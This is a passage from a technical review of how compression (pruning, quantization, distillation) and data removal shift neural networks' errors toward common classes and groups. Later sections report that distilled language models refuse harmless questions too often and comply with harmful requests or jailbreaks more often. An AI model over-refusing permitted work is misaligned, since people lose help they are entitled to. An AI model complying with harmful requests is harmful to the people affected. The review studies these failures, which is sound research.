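| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 8-bit (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

Some of the affected classes improved, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. Pruning did more damage than quantization. On CIFAR-10, a simpler task, one of the ten classes was affected at 50% sparsity and two were affected at 90%.

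The 16-bit row is a useful baseline for the others. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would look affected by chance, only slightly fewer than the 58 in this row. Storing weights in 16 bits also barely alters a network, yet 2,019 images changed their most frequent label. Most of those changes probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs. If so, the same is true of most of the 2,193 images at 50% sparsity, and only heavier pruning has effects clearly larger than this variation.

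The researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, some on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed and some on which they agreed. Of the images that caused disagreement, 59% showed several objects (compared with 40% of the other images), 44% required a fine distinction such as rock crab or fiddler crab (compared with 9%), and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label (compared with 9%). Blur and similar defects were no more common. The unpruned networks were right on only about 40% of the disagreements, so these images were already difficult before pruning. Some disagreements are also hardly failures, because a photograph of a canoe and a paddle can move from one defensible label to the other.

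ImageNet's classes are all of roughly similar size, so these results provide little evidence about rare ones. The follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, used CelebA, which is severely imbalanced. The task was to decide whether a person has blond hair. Blond women made up about 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive and false negative rates changed differently for men and women. The pruned rates below are calculated from the relative changes the paper reports.

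| | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, labelled not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Not blond, labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |

The researchers emphasized the relative increase in false positives, which was 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. But in absolute terms the increase for men is under half a percentage point, and the largest change in the table is in the share of blond women the model missed, which rose by 7.7 points. Which group pruning hurts more depends on whether one compares relative or absolute changes.

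Together with the error rates for each sex, these rates imply that about 2% of the men and 20% of the women in the test photographs were blond. Among 10,000 women, pruning would then remove about 156 correct "blond" labels and add 21 false ones, a net shift of 135 toward "not blond". Among 10,000 men, it would remove 12 correct labels and add 45 false ones, a net shift of 33 toward "blond". Overall, the pruned networks shifted toward "not blond", the more common answer, as the theory of a constant default would predict, but this shift came entirely from women. An offset that is the same for every face cannot shift the labels for men and women in opposite directions. The pruned networks linked blond hair to women slightly less closely than the originals did, although both mislabelled most blond men.

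### Small groups and weak classes

Tran and colleagues' bound on excess loss predicts that small groups are more exposed to it. They tested this on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, using networks that sorted the faces by ethnicity. White faces made up 42% of the data and a mixed category called "Others" made up 7%. Averaged over ten repetitions, accuracy on White faces held steady as pruning increased and rose at the highest levels, while accuracy on "Others" dropped sharply.

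The network in this experiment predicts ethnicity, so the groups being compared are also the labels. Accuracy on White faces rose while overall accuracy fell, which suggests that the network was labelling more faces White. Tran and colleagues reported accuracy for each group but not which wrong labels the network chose, so their results cannot confirm this. Group size may not fully explain the results either, because the unpruned network was already much less accurate on "Others", a catch-all category that is probably harder to recognize.

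In a different task on the same faces, the accuracy lost to pruning does not follow group size. *FairGRAPE* (2022) compared pruning methods on networks that classify faces as male or female, and broke down their accuracy by race. SNIP, a method that keeps the connections whose removal would change the training loss most, lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on White faces, 1.1 on Black faces, 1.6 on Indian faces and 4.4 on Asian faces. With another method, GraSP, the drops were 6.3, 4.2, 3.6 and 7.4 points. White faces dominate the dataset, but accuracy fell more on them than on Black or Indian faces. A network cannot gain accuracy on White faces by defaulting to the label "White", because that label is not a possible answer in this task. Accuracy fell most on Asian faces under both methods, and the unpruned network was also least accurate on them.

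Perhaps, then, pruning harms whatever a network already does badly. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, isolated this possibility by using datasets in which every class has the same number of examples. Their basic quantity is the **recall balance** of a class $c$, its recall $R^c$ minus the network's accuracy $A$. Dividing by accuracy gives the normalized version,

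$$\bar{B}^c = \frac{R^c - A}{A},$$

and the **intensification ratio** is $\bar{B}^c$ after pruning divided by $\bar{B}^c$ before. A ratio above 1 means that a strong class has become relatively stronger or a weak class relatively weaker.

In their example, a network with 80% accuracy has a recall of 90% on class X and 70% on class Y. Pruning lowers accuracy to 60% and the two recalls to 70% and 50%. Each class is still 10 points from the average, but dividing by the lower accuracy raises the relative imbalance from $10/80 = 1/8$ to $10/60 = 1/6$, so the intensification ratio is $4/3$. Good and colleagues defend this division by pointing out that in a two-class task a recall of 50% is no better than a guess, which the unchanged gap of 10 points would hide.

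They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, using four collections of small images. They pruned each network to between a half and a fiftieth of its original weights and then trained it further. To summarize each network, they fitted a line through its classes, with the normalized balance before pruning on one axis and the balance after pruning on the other. The slope is a weighted average of the intensification ratios that gives little weight to classes near the average, whose ratios are unstable.

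Light pruning generally produced slopes below 1, and heavy pruning produced slopes above 1. For one standard network on CIFAR-10, the variance of recall across classes fell from 0.0038 to 0.0034 when half the weights were removed, but rose to 0.0142 when only 2% remained. The standard deviation was about 6 percentage points before pruning, slightly less after light pruning, and about 12 points with 2% of the weights left. At heavy pruning levels, the variance tended to increase more in smaller networks, and over much of the range it increased more on harder datasets. The decrease after light pruning is harder to interpret because the pruned networks also received training that the originals did not.

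Random pruning, which removes weights regardless of their importance, instead produced negative slopes, so classes that had been strong before pruning tended to end up weak. The variance of recall jumped to 0.15 with half the weights gone, which is possible only if recall is very high for some classes and very low for others. This pattern would be expected if the networks assigned most images to a few labels, though this can't be confirmed from recall alone. If they did, those labels were default answers that neither class size nor the original network's strengths would have predicted.

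### Rare diseases

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied two collections of chest X-rays in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* Each collection had 19 or 20 possible findings, several of which could appear in the same image. The number of training images per finding ranged from under 100 to over 70,000. For each collection, they trained 30 networks and then set up to 95% of each network's weights to zero, starting with the smallest.

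Average performance did not drop significantly until sparsity reached 60% to 65%. The rarer the disease, the less pruning it took to reduce its score by a fifth. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which this drop occurred was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. At 95% sparsity, rarer diseases had also lost a larger share of their score, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections. Scores for diseases that often occur together declined in similar ways, even when one disease was much rarer than the other.

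Holste and colleagues also identified the 5% of X-rays on which the original and heavily pruned networks agreed least. The five rarest classes appeared 3 to 15 times as often in these X-rays as in the others. Six radiologists rated a sample of them as somewhat harder to diagnose and lower in quality, but the differences were not statistically significant across the 240 images rated in total.

Until recently it was unclear whether this pattern occurred only when the smallest weights were removed. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested four pruning methods on two architectures, using one of the X-ray collections and a set of skin images in which the most common lesion has 54 times as many training examples as the rarest. Performance on rarer classes generally declined earlier and further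 under all four methods, with exceptions for individual classes. SNIP preserved the rarer classes best, but the comparison is uneven because the SNIP and GraSP networks were trained after pruning, while the networks that lost their smallest weights or random weights received no further training. Khalid and colleagues hypothesize that networks encode common diseases redundantly, while rare ones depend on a few connections.

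Both medical studies measured average precision, which depends only on the order in which a network ranks the X-rays. To compute it for hernia, one sorts all X-rays from highest to lowest hernia score, notes at each true case what share of the X-rays so far show a hernia, and averages these shares. If pruning lowered every hernia score by the same amount, a network with a fixed cutoff would diagnose fewer hernias, but its average precision would not change. Average precision therefore does not detect this kind of shift, which pushes errors in one direction. The losses that these studies did find are losses of the ability to tell sick from healthy, and adjusting the cutoff would not repair them.

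Average precision also exaggerates the link between class frequency and forgetting at extreme sparsity. A network that ranks images at random has an average precision about equal to the share of images in the class. In the test set that Khalid and colleagues used, 38% of the X-rays have no finding and 0.26% show a calcified aorta. If both classes started at a score of 0.60, a network that ended up ranking at random would lose 37% of its score on the common class and over 99% on the rare one, although it could no longer detect either. The earlier decline of rare diseases under moderate pruning is better evidence of the link, but the higher random score for common classes also slows their decline there.

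There is less evidence on quantization. In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) quantized networks that diagnose skin conditions and compared accuracy across patient groups. At 8 bits, the results were close to those of the original networks. With simple rounding to 4 bits, the small network DeiT-Tiny kept its average accuracy on one dataset (81.3% before, 81.4% after), but the accuracy gap between sex groups, including patients of unknown sex, grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points. On a dataset grouped by skin type, rounding to 4 bits narrowed the gaps of all three networks tested, but only because accuracy fell for every group. ResNet-18's average accuracy fell from 50.6% to 23.4%, and its gap fell from 12.9 to 8.9 points. Relative to average accuracy, as Good and colleagues would measure it, that gap grew from about 25% to 38%.

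### Where the errors go

Most of these experiments measured which classes or groups a compressed network handles worse. Tran, Good, Holste, Khalid, Woergaard and their colleagues did not count which wrong labels the networks gave, and neither did *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* or *FairGRAPE*. The blond-hair study did in effect, because it had only two possible labels, so every error was either a false positive or a false negative.

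In 2023, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, measured the lean toward common answers directly. They trained networks to judge all 40 CelebA attributes at once, from "wearing necktie" to "double chin". On average, the commoner value of an attribute (having it or not having it) covers 80% of the photographs. For each attribute they computed

$$\frac{\text{number of images given the rarer value}}{\text{number of images that truly have it}}.$$

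A network that assigned the rarer value as often as it occurs would score 1. The unpruned networks averaged 0.90, and those with 99.5% of their weights removed averaged 0.81. For every 200 photographs that have the rarer value, an unpruned network would therefore assign that value to about 180 photographs, and a pruned one to about 162. Accuracy rose slightly, from 90.4% to 91.1%, even though the score fell, so the pruned networks would have looked better on an ordinary benchmark.

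The pruned networks leaned more toward the common answer, without a fall in accuracy, because they were less certain. The share of predictions with a probability between 10% and 90% roughly doubled, and the probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than the original networks' did. This uncertainty becomes a lean toward the common answer when a cutoff turns probabilities into labels. Suppose a network cannot tell 100 faces apart, and 30 of them have a double chin. The accurate estimate is 30% for each face, so with the usual cutoff of 50%, the network labels none of them as having a double chin. This resembles the drift toward a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs, except that here the lost detail comes from pruning.

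As a remedy, Iofinova and colleagues tried a **threshold correction**. For each attribute, they chose a new cutoff so that the number of positive predictions on a separate validation set matched the true number. Almost by definition, this removes the overall tendency to predict an attribute too often or too rarely. They also measured how far a network exaggerates links between attributes and groups, for example by comparing the share of men among faces labelled "double chin" with the share among faces that really have one. Without the correction, this exaggeration grew little up to 90% or 95% sparsity and more steeply beyond. The new cutoffs reduced it at every sparsity level and nearly eliminated it up to 90%, even though they took no account of anyone's sex, age or skin.

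In the margin decomposition, moving a cutoff adds the same constant to every margin, so it can cancel an offset but cannot restore distinctions that the network no longer makes. To address those lost distinctions, Iofinova and colleagues replaced the pruned network's answers with human labels on the images about which the original network was least certain. Correcting 5% of the answers this way reduced the exaggeration at 99.5% sparsity by 23%. The choice of images depends only on the original network, so a developer could draw up the list before compressing anything.

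How the networks were trained mattered as much as how heavily they were pruned. When a network learned only one attribute, its bias barely changed with sparsity but was already severe without pruning. For "oval face", the unpruned network scored 0.52, compared with 0.84 when it learned all 40 attributes together. Iofinova and colleagues also did not see the accuracy loss that Hooker and colleagues had found at 90% sparsity. They attribute this to training for longer and to removing the smallest weights across the whole network, whereas the earlier work had removed the same share from every layer.

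An experiment outside image recognition shows how much that last choice can matter. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned 80% of the weights in small networks that sort internet traffic into 33 kinds of attack and one harmless class. The first layer of the main network has only 192 weights. Removing the same share from every layer left 38 there and disconnected almost half of that layer's filters from the input. Recall fell substantially for 17 of the 34 classes. The average score across classes, which combines recall with the share of correct alarms, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas either left the first layer intact or removed the smallest weights across the whole network, the score fell by only 0.013. Most of the damage therefore came from how the pruning was distributed across layers, not from the loss of capacity.

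Biswas also found that the damaged detector labelled attacks as the wrong kind of attack and raised false alarms about harmless traffic at double the original rate, but did not pass attacks as harmless more often. On the classes it handled worst, it misidentified 72% of the traffic, compared with 47% for the original. An equally large drop in recall could also have come from passing more attacks as harmless, which would have been much more dangerous.

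### When smaller networks serve minorities better

Adding capacity can also hurt small groups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in CelebA. They measured errors separately for blond and non-blond men and women, and reweighted the training loss so that these four groups counted equally despite their different sizes. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Wide networks that fitted every training example had error rates above 60% on their worst group, blond men, although their average error over all faces was lower.

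A second task, telling waterbirds from landbirds, gave the same result. Most waterbirds in the training data appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background is a spurious cue that usually matches the label but has nothing to do with the bird. Reweighting makes errors on the exceptions count more during training. Because a small network cannot memorize the exceptions, it has to use features of the bird itself to get them right. A large network can rely on the background and memorize the few waterbirds on land, so it makes no errors in training but fails on new images of waterbirds on land.

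Sagawa and colleagues supported this explanation with artificial data in which they controlled the cue. When they removed the cue or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group too. On real images, they found that the small network's advantage depends on reweighting, since networks trained without it did badly on minority groups at every size.

The two sets of results can both be true because the experiments changed different things. Sagawa and colleagues trained small networks from the start with a loss that heavily penalized errors on minorities. Hooker and colleagues pruned networks that started large and learned from an ordinary loss. Nothing pushed those networks to replace a shortcut with a better feature as their capacity shrank, so they could lose what they had memorized about exceptions. The unpruned blond-hair networks already missed 62.7% of blond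 men, about the same share as the wide networks of Sagawa and colleagues, and pruning raised that modestly to 67.9%.

On the bird images, the network's default answer follows the background, even when the background suggests the rarer label. When the network misclassifies a waterbird over land, it answers "landbird", and when it misclassifies a landbird over water, it answers "waterbird". Predicting these errors would require knowing which shortcut the network had learned, not just which class is most common.

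Sagawa and colleagues didn't prune their networks, but their explanation suggests that pruning a large network and then retraining it with a reweighted loss could improve its accuracy on minority groups, because the smaller network would have less capacity to memorize exceptions. Their results give no reason to expect this gain if the retraining uses the ordinary loss.

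## Experiments with distilled models

A distilled student is usually smaller than its teacher, and it learned partly or wholly from the teacher's answers. If it does worse than the teacher on rare classes, either difference could be the cause. To separate them, researchers train another model of the student's size on the same data without a teacher. Studies of image classifiers usually include this control, but studies of chat models often don't.

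### How a teacher's lean reaches the student

A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_i^{\tau} = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ these are the ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures flatten them. In the version that Nguyen, Phan and Ta (2026) give in *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization*, the student's loss on one example is

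$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_S) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T^{\tau} \,\|\, p_S^{\tau}).$$

The cross-entropy term, CE, penalizes the student for giving the true label $y$ a low probability, and the KL divergence penalizes it for departing from the teacher's probabilities. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and the factor $\tau^2$ keeps the teacher's influence from weakening at high temperatures.

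If a training set has many domestic cats and few lynxes, the teacher might score a lynx photograph from it 3 for cat, 2 for lynx and 0 for dog. At $\tau = 1$, these scores become probabilities of 70.5% cat, 26.0% lynx and 3.5% dog, while the true label is 100% lynx. The loss is lowest when the student outputs the weighted average of the two, with weight $\alpha$ on the teacher's probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that average is 63% lynx and 35% cat, so the student still learns the right answer. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it is 41% lynx and 56% cat, so minimizing the loss now leads to the wrong answer. A higher temperature narrows the gap between the teacher's probabilities but can't reverse their order. At $\tau = 4$, they are 44% cat and 35% lynx. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes the general point that such fixes soften a teacher's bias but still train the student to imitate the teacher.

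Large teachers usually classify their training images correctly, so the effect is often subtler than this. For a photograph of a lynx, a teacher might assign 60% probability to "lynx" and 38% to "cat", while assigning almost none to "lynx" for photographs of cats. The student would then learn smaller margins for lynxes than for cats, which amounts to an offset toward the common class.

*Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (Kim, 2025) measured a teacher's lean toward common classes on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In a typical batch from the balanced version, the teacher gave 35% of its total probability to the first third of the classes and 32% to the last third. In a long-tailed version, where the first third are the most common classes and the last third the rarest, the shares were 44% and 26%. Some of that difference may come from the batch itself, if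 it contained more images of common classes.

Kim also splits the teacher's part of the loss into two pieces, with the classes sorted into groups $\mathcal{G}$ (common, medium and rare):

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^T \| p^S) = \mathrm{KL}(p^T_{\mathcal{G}} \| p^S_{\mathcal{G}}) + \sum_{\mathcal{G}} p^T_{\mathcal{G}}\; \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{p}^T_{\mathcal{G}} \| \tilde{p}^S_{\mathcal{G}}).$$

One term compares how much total probability each group gets, and the other compares how the classes within a group share it. The teacher's own probability for a group, $p^T_{\mathcal{G}}$, weights the comparison within that group. A teacher that seldom predicts rare classes therefore teaches the student less about telling them apart.

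### Which classes gain and which lose

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found an early sign that distillation's gains are uneven. They trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet with and without another ResNet-34 as its teacher, so a difference in model size could not explain the results. Distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered average accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. The second figure comes from a small sample, since ImageNet has only 50 standard test images per class, and the ten worst classes may differ between the two models. But the worst-ten average fell in all six combinations of teacher and student size tested, by 0.4 to 3.8 points.

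Rarity alone did not predict which classes lost accuracy. On balanced CIFAR-100, distillation helped even the worst class. When Lukasik and colleagues removed images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest, distillation still raised average accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the ten rarest classes by about 2 points. On a version of CIFAR-10 with the same imbalance, it raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points. They attribute the losses to classes on which the teacher is confidently wrong. They sorted the classes in the imbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy and found that in five groups the teacher, on average, scored a wrong label above the correct one. In those groups the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher.

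*What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) compared distilled students with their teachers and with undistilled controls on balanced data, using five training runs for each kind of model. It counted the classes whose accuracy, relative to the model's overall accuracy, differed significantly between models. With a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet, the student distilled at a temperature of 2 differed from the control on 77 of 1,000 classes and from the teacher on 314. At a temperature of 10, it differed from the control on 408 and from the teacher on 86. About 50 classes would differ by chance, so the student closely resembled the control at the lower temperature and the teacher at the higher one. The counts combine gains and losses, so they don't show which classes distillation favored.

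Resembling the teacher can improve a small model. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained networks to recognize smiles in CelebA and measured the gaps between younger and older people in true positive and false positive rates. The larger of the two gaps was 4.7 points for the teacher, 6.1 for the undistilled small network, and 5.0 for a student distilled at a temperature of 10. Small size had widened the gap, and distillation removed most of the increase. However, they had balanced the numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces beforehand, so there was no majority label for the teacher to favor.

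Kim's experiments test the case where the teacher does have one. The table gives accuracy on the rarest third of classes, then on all classes, for a long-tailed version of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and the test set was balanced.

| Student (teacher) | Teacher | Same-size model, no teacher | Distilled student |
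|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8×4 (ResNet32×4) | 9.5% / 35.4% | 4.7% / 30.6% | 3.4% / 31.4% |
| VGG8 (VGG13) | 6.3% / 29.7% | 6.9% / 30.0% | 4.0% / 31.0% |
| ShuffleNetV1 (ResNet32×4) | 9.5% / 35.4% | 4.7% / 22.8% | 5.6% / 30.7% |
| MobileNetV2 (VGG13) | 6.3% / 29.7% | 4.0% / 23.0% | 3.3% / 28.4% |

Distillation improved overall accuracy in all four pairs but lowered accuracy on the rare classes in three of them. The same-size control shows that ResNet8×4 fell short of its teacher on the rare classes mostly because it is small, and distillation slightly widened the gap. VGG8's shortfall came entirely from distillation, not from its size.

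The harm depends on severe class imbalance. At a ratio of 10 to 1, distillation raised rare-class accuracy in three of the same four pairs, and on long-tailed versions of ImageNet, with ratios up to 20 to 1, it raised it in every case. Nguyen and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but their CIFAR-10 results follow a similar pattern. Compared with training the small network alone, distillation raised accuracy by 0.5 points when the classes were balanced and lowered it by about a point at ratios of 50 and 100 to 1. They found no such trend on CIFAR-100.

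Kim then scaled the teacher's probabilities so that the three groups received equal totals, and gave each group equal weight in the loss. ResNet8×4's accuracy on rare classes rose from 3.4% to 10.5%, higher than the teacher's. This supports the idea that the teacher's bias toward common classes had lowered the student's accuracy on rare ones, but the correction also gives the student information about which classes are rare. Training a small network with a reweighted loss and no teacher would show how much of the gain came from that information alone.

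Teachers can also pass on shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by its background. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that students relied on these shortcuts more than their teachers did, even when the teachers' training had discouraged them. The paper suggests that a student may amplify whatever bias remains in its teacher.

### Distilled language models beside pruned and quantized ones

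Von Rad and colleagues' comparison of compression methods included only students built directly from their teachers. The two Minitron models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B with about half the parameters, one made by deleting layers (Depth) and the other by narrowing them (Width). Low-Rank Clone is a similar reduction of Qwen-2.5-7B. The scores below are percentages of the original model's score.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
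|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Half the weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 85.5 | 47.5 | 100.9 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Distilled (Minitron-Depth) | 92.3 | 47.0 | 86.4 |
| Distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95.1 | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | | | |
| Half the weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 93.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 99.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
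| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 91.9 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

The distilled models kept over 90% of their knowledge scores but lost much of their reasoning. Among the versions of each original model, a distilled one had the lowest safety score, though for Llama the margin was very small. Across all 17 combinations of method and model, safety was almost uncorrelated with general performance (rank correlation −0.04). The pruned Llama, for example, lost half of its reasoning score, but its safety score did not fall.

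The safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and avoidance of exaggerated caution, so it does not show whether a model fails by refusing too much or too little. A model that began to refuse everything would gain on the first two parts and lose on the third. Von Rad and colleagues also did not test a model of the same size trained without a teacher, so it is unclear whether the losses came from distillation or from the deleted layers and connections.

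### Refusal in students of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek distilled one of them, R1, into six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) asked the six models risky questions in Chinese and compared each with the ordinary chat model of the same family and size.

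The overall refusal rate hardly changed, with differences ranging from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 2.6, but refusals in two categories shifted in opposite directions. All six distilled models refused discriminatory requests less often, by 2.5 to 9.1 points, while five of the six refused "violation of values" requests more often.

According to DeepSeek's release notes, five of the six students started from plain pretrained models and only the largest started from a chat model, though Zhang and colleagues treat the chat models as the students' starting points. The five smaller students probably had little refusal behavior to lose, and must have learned much of what they have from the distillation data.

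*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also found that students of reasoning models were too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. They refused 32.00% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for ordinary chat models. Yet they declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where admitting ignorance would be sensible. They protected private information better than the chat models, leaking it in 49.70% of cases under one form of attack, compared with 96.53%.

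Refusal may also work differently in these students. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama student of R1 refused depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision gradually. The paper suggests that a student may learn the form of deliberation by imitating it, without gaining its full function. This is a guess, because it rests on a comparison of only two quite different models.

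### Size, data or further training

Distillation could weaken refusal because small models lack the capacity for it, because the training data contains few refusals, or because any further training erodes what a model learned earlier. Comparing a student before and after distillation rules out size, which stays the same. A control trained on the same prompts with human-written answers shows how much training weakens refusal without a teacher. Adding only refusals to the data shows whether their scarcity mattered.

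Small size does not seem to be the main obstacle to safety. Zhang and colleagues further trained R1 and its six students on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples, which raised refusal rates by 18.4 points on average without a notable loss of reasoning ability. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), an R1 student's safety improved by 25.3% after training on data from another model of similar size, but its reasoning got worse.

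Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used both the comparison with the original and the control without a teacher. Their students were small chat models that already had safety training. The training data, about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, rarely called for refusal. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, in that order.

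| Student | Before | Further training, no teacher | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% / 12.2% | 28.7% / 22.5% | 30.9% / 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% / 11.6% | 53.2% / 13.3% | 51.4% / 19.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36.3% / 17.7% | 41.7% / 31.9% | 41.0% / 30.8% |

Much of the damage also occurred when the models were trained further without a teacher. This ordinary training did slightly more harm than distillation for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both benchmarks. Distillation was clearly worse only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma. Noise can't explain the largest change, because deciding every response by coin toss would have raised Gemma's compliance to only 50%. But Budathoki and colleagues scored answers to harmless instructions only for quality and did not report how often the models refused those instructions, so it is unclear whether over-refusal also fell.

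The lack of refusals in the data doesn't fully explain the results either. All the runs in the table used the chat format, which puts special markers around the user's and the assistant's turns. When the same examples appeared as plain text during distillation, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%. Its refusal direction also stayed almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original's, against 0.53 after distillation in the chat format). But Llama's compliance on HarmBench still rose to 29.8% with plain text. The plain format also brought smaller gains on ordinary tasks.

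*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) applied a similar control to another kind of refusal. The test questions concern two people, and the correct answer is "unknown" because the text gives no basis for choosing between them. Because the models sample their answers, Rath first ran each original model repeatedly to measure how often "unknown" changed to a stereotyped answer by chance. For Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 0.3%. Beyond this chance rate, training on human-written answers changed 3.0 to 6.4% of the "unknown" answers to stereotyped ones, and distillation on the same prompts changed 5.8 to 8.0%.

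The students became more likely to name someone instead of answering "unknown". In the answers that changed, they chose the person the stereotype suggests only slightly more often than the other person. For another model, OLMo-2-1B, chance alone changed 27% of "unknown" answers to stereotyped ones, which is too many to draw any conclusion about distillation from that model.

Most of the new stereotyped answers came on questions where the teacher abstained. The students had learned from the teacher's replies to about 52,000 general prompts. Almost none of those replies were refusals, so the students had little chance to learn to abstain. Over-refusal may also fail to transfer. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not over-refuse. *SafeSteer* uses a localized form of distillation, which may have limited what the students copied.

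Adding refusals to the data has had mixed results. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three students on a teacher's safe replies and made them easier to jailbreak. Training only on simple refusals lowered the jailbreak success rate for two of them, by 1.7 and 6.7 points, but still raised it by 7.0 points for the third.

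Rath added "unknown" answers to the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B, in shares from 1% to 7%, and the model learned to abstain too often. On school science questions with an extra option, "Cannot be determined", it chose that option 63 to 95% of the time, compared with 14% for the original model, although every question had a right answer. Without the extra option, its accuracy was close to normal. Pairing each unanswerable question with a matching answerable one didn't teach the model when to abstain, whereas in Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment, "I don't know" labels on unfamiliar questions did teach a model to abstain selectively. All of Rath's over-abstaining students scored better than before on the usual measures of bias, which count an abstention as fair even when the text contains the answer.

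## Experiments that remove training data

Rath's small model learned to abstain far too often when a few percent of its training answers were "unknown", so a slight change in the data can produce a strong default. Other researchers have studied such effects without shrinking the network. They remove examples to save computing time, vary the number of refusals in a fine-tuning set, or filter whole topics out of pretraining. Most of these models never learned the missing behavior, so their errors show how a network acts without that training rather than how it acts when its weights are damaged.

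### Subsets that thin out some classes

EL2N, a common score for selecting training examples, measures how far a briefly trained network's probabilities are from the correct label, so a high score marks a difficult example. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out for a very simple classifier that it is better to keep the hardest examples when data is plentiful and the easiest when it is scarce. They found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet they could discard 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

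Difficulty varies between classes as well as within them. In some ImageNet classes nearly every image has a low score, and in others nearly every image has a high one, so a single cutoff for the whole dataset removes much of some classes and little of others. To measure this, Sorscher and colleagues compared random pairs of classes and averaged the size of the smaller class as a share of the larger. This balance score fell as they removed more images, under every method except random choice. It fell whether they discarded easy images, which mainly shrinks the easy classes, or hard images, which mainly shrinks the hard ones.

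They addressed this by setting a minimum for each class, equal to half the images it would have kept if all classes had shrunk equally. If every class has 1,000 images and the method keeps 40% of the dataset, an equal cut would leave 400 per class, so the minimum is 200. Accuracy was better with the minimum than without it. With 80% of ImageNet kept, accuracy on individual classes stayed close to that of a network trained on everything, dropping very slightly on the classes that were already hardest. This was a mild test because only 20% of the images were removed and the minimum was presumably in place.

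In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found much larger effects when more data was removed. On CIFAR-100, selecting data by a score called Dynamic Uncertainty gave arguably the best average accuracy of the methods they tested with one standard network. But when only 10% of the data was kept, it had removed entire classes, and it generally removed the most examples from classes the network already classified poorly. A network that never sees an example of a class learns not to use its label, so it mislabels every image of that class. Average accuracy barely reflects this, because losing one class in a hundred lowers it by at most one percentage point.

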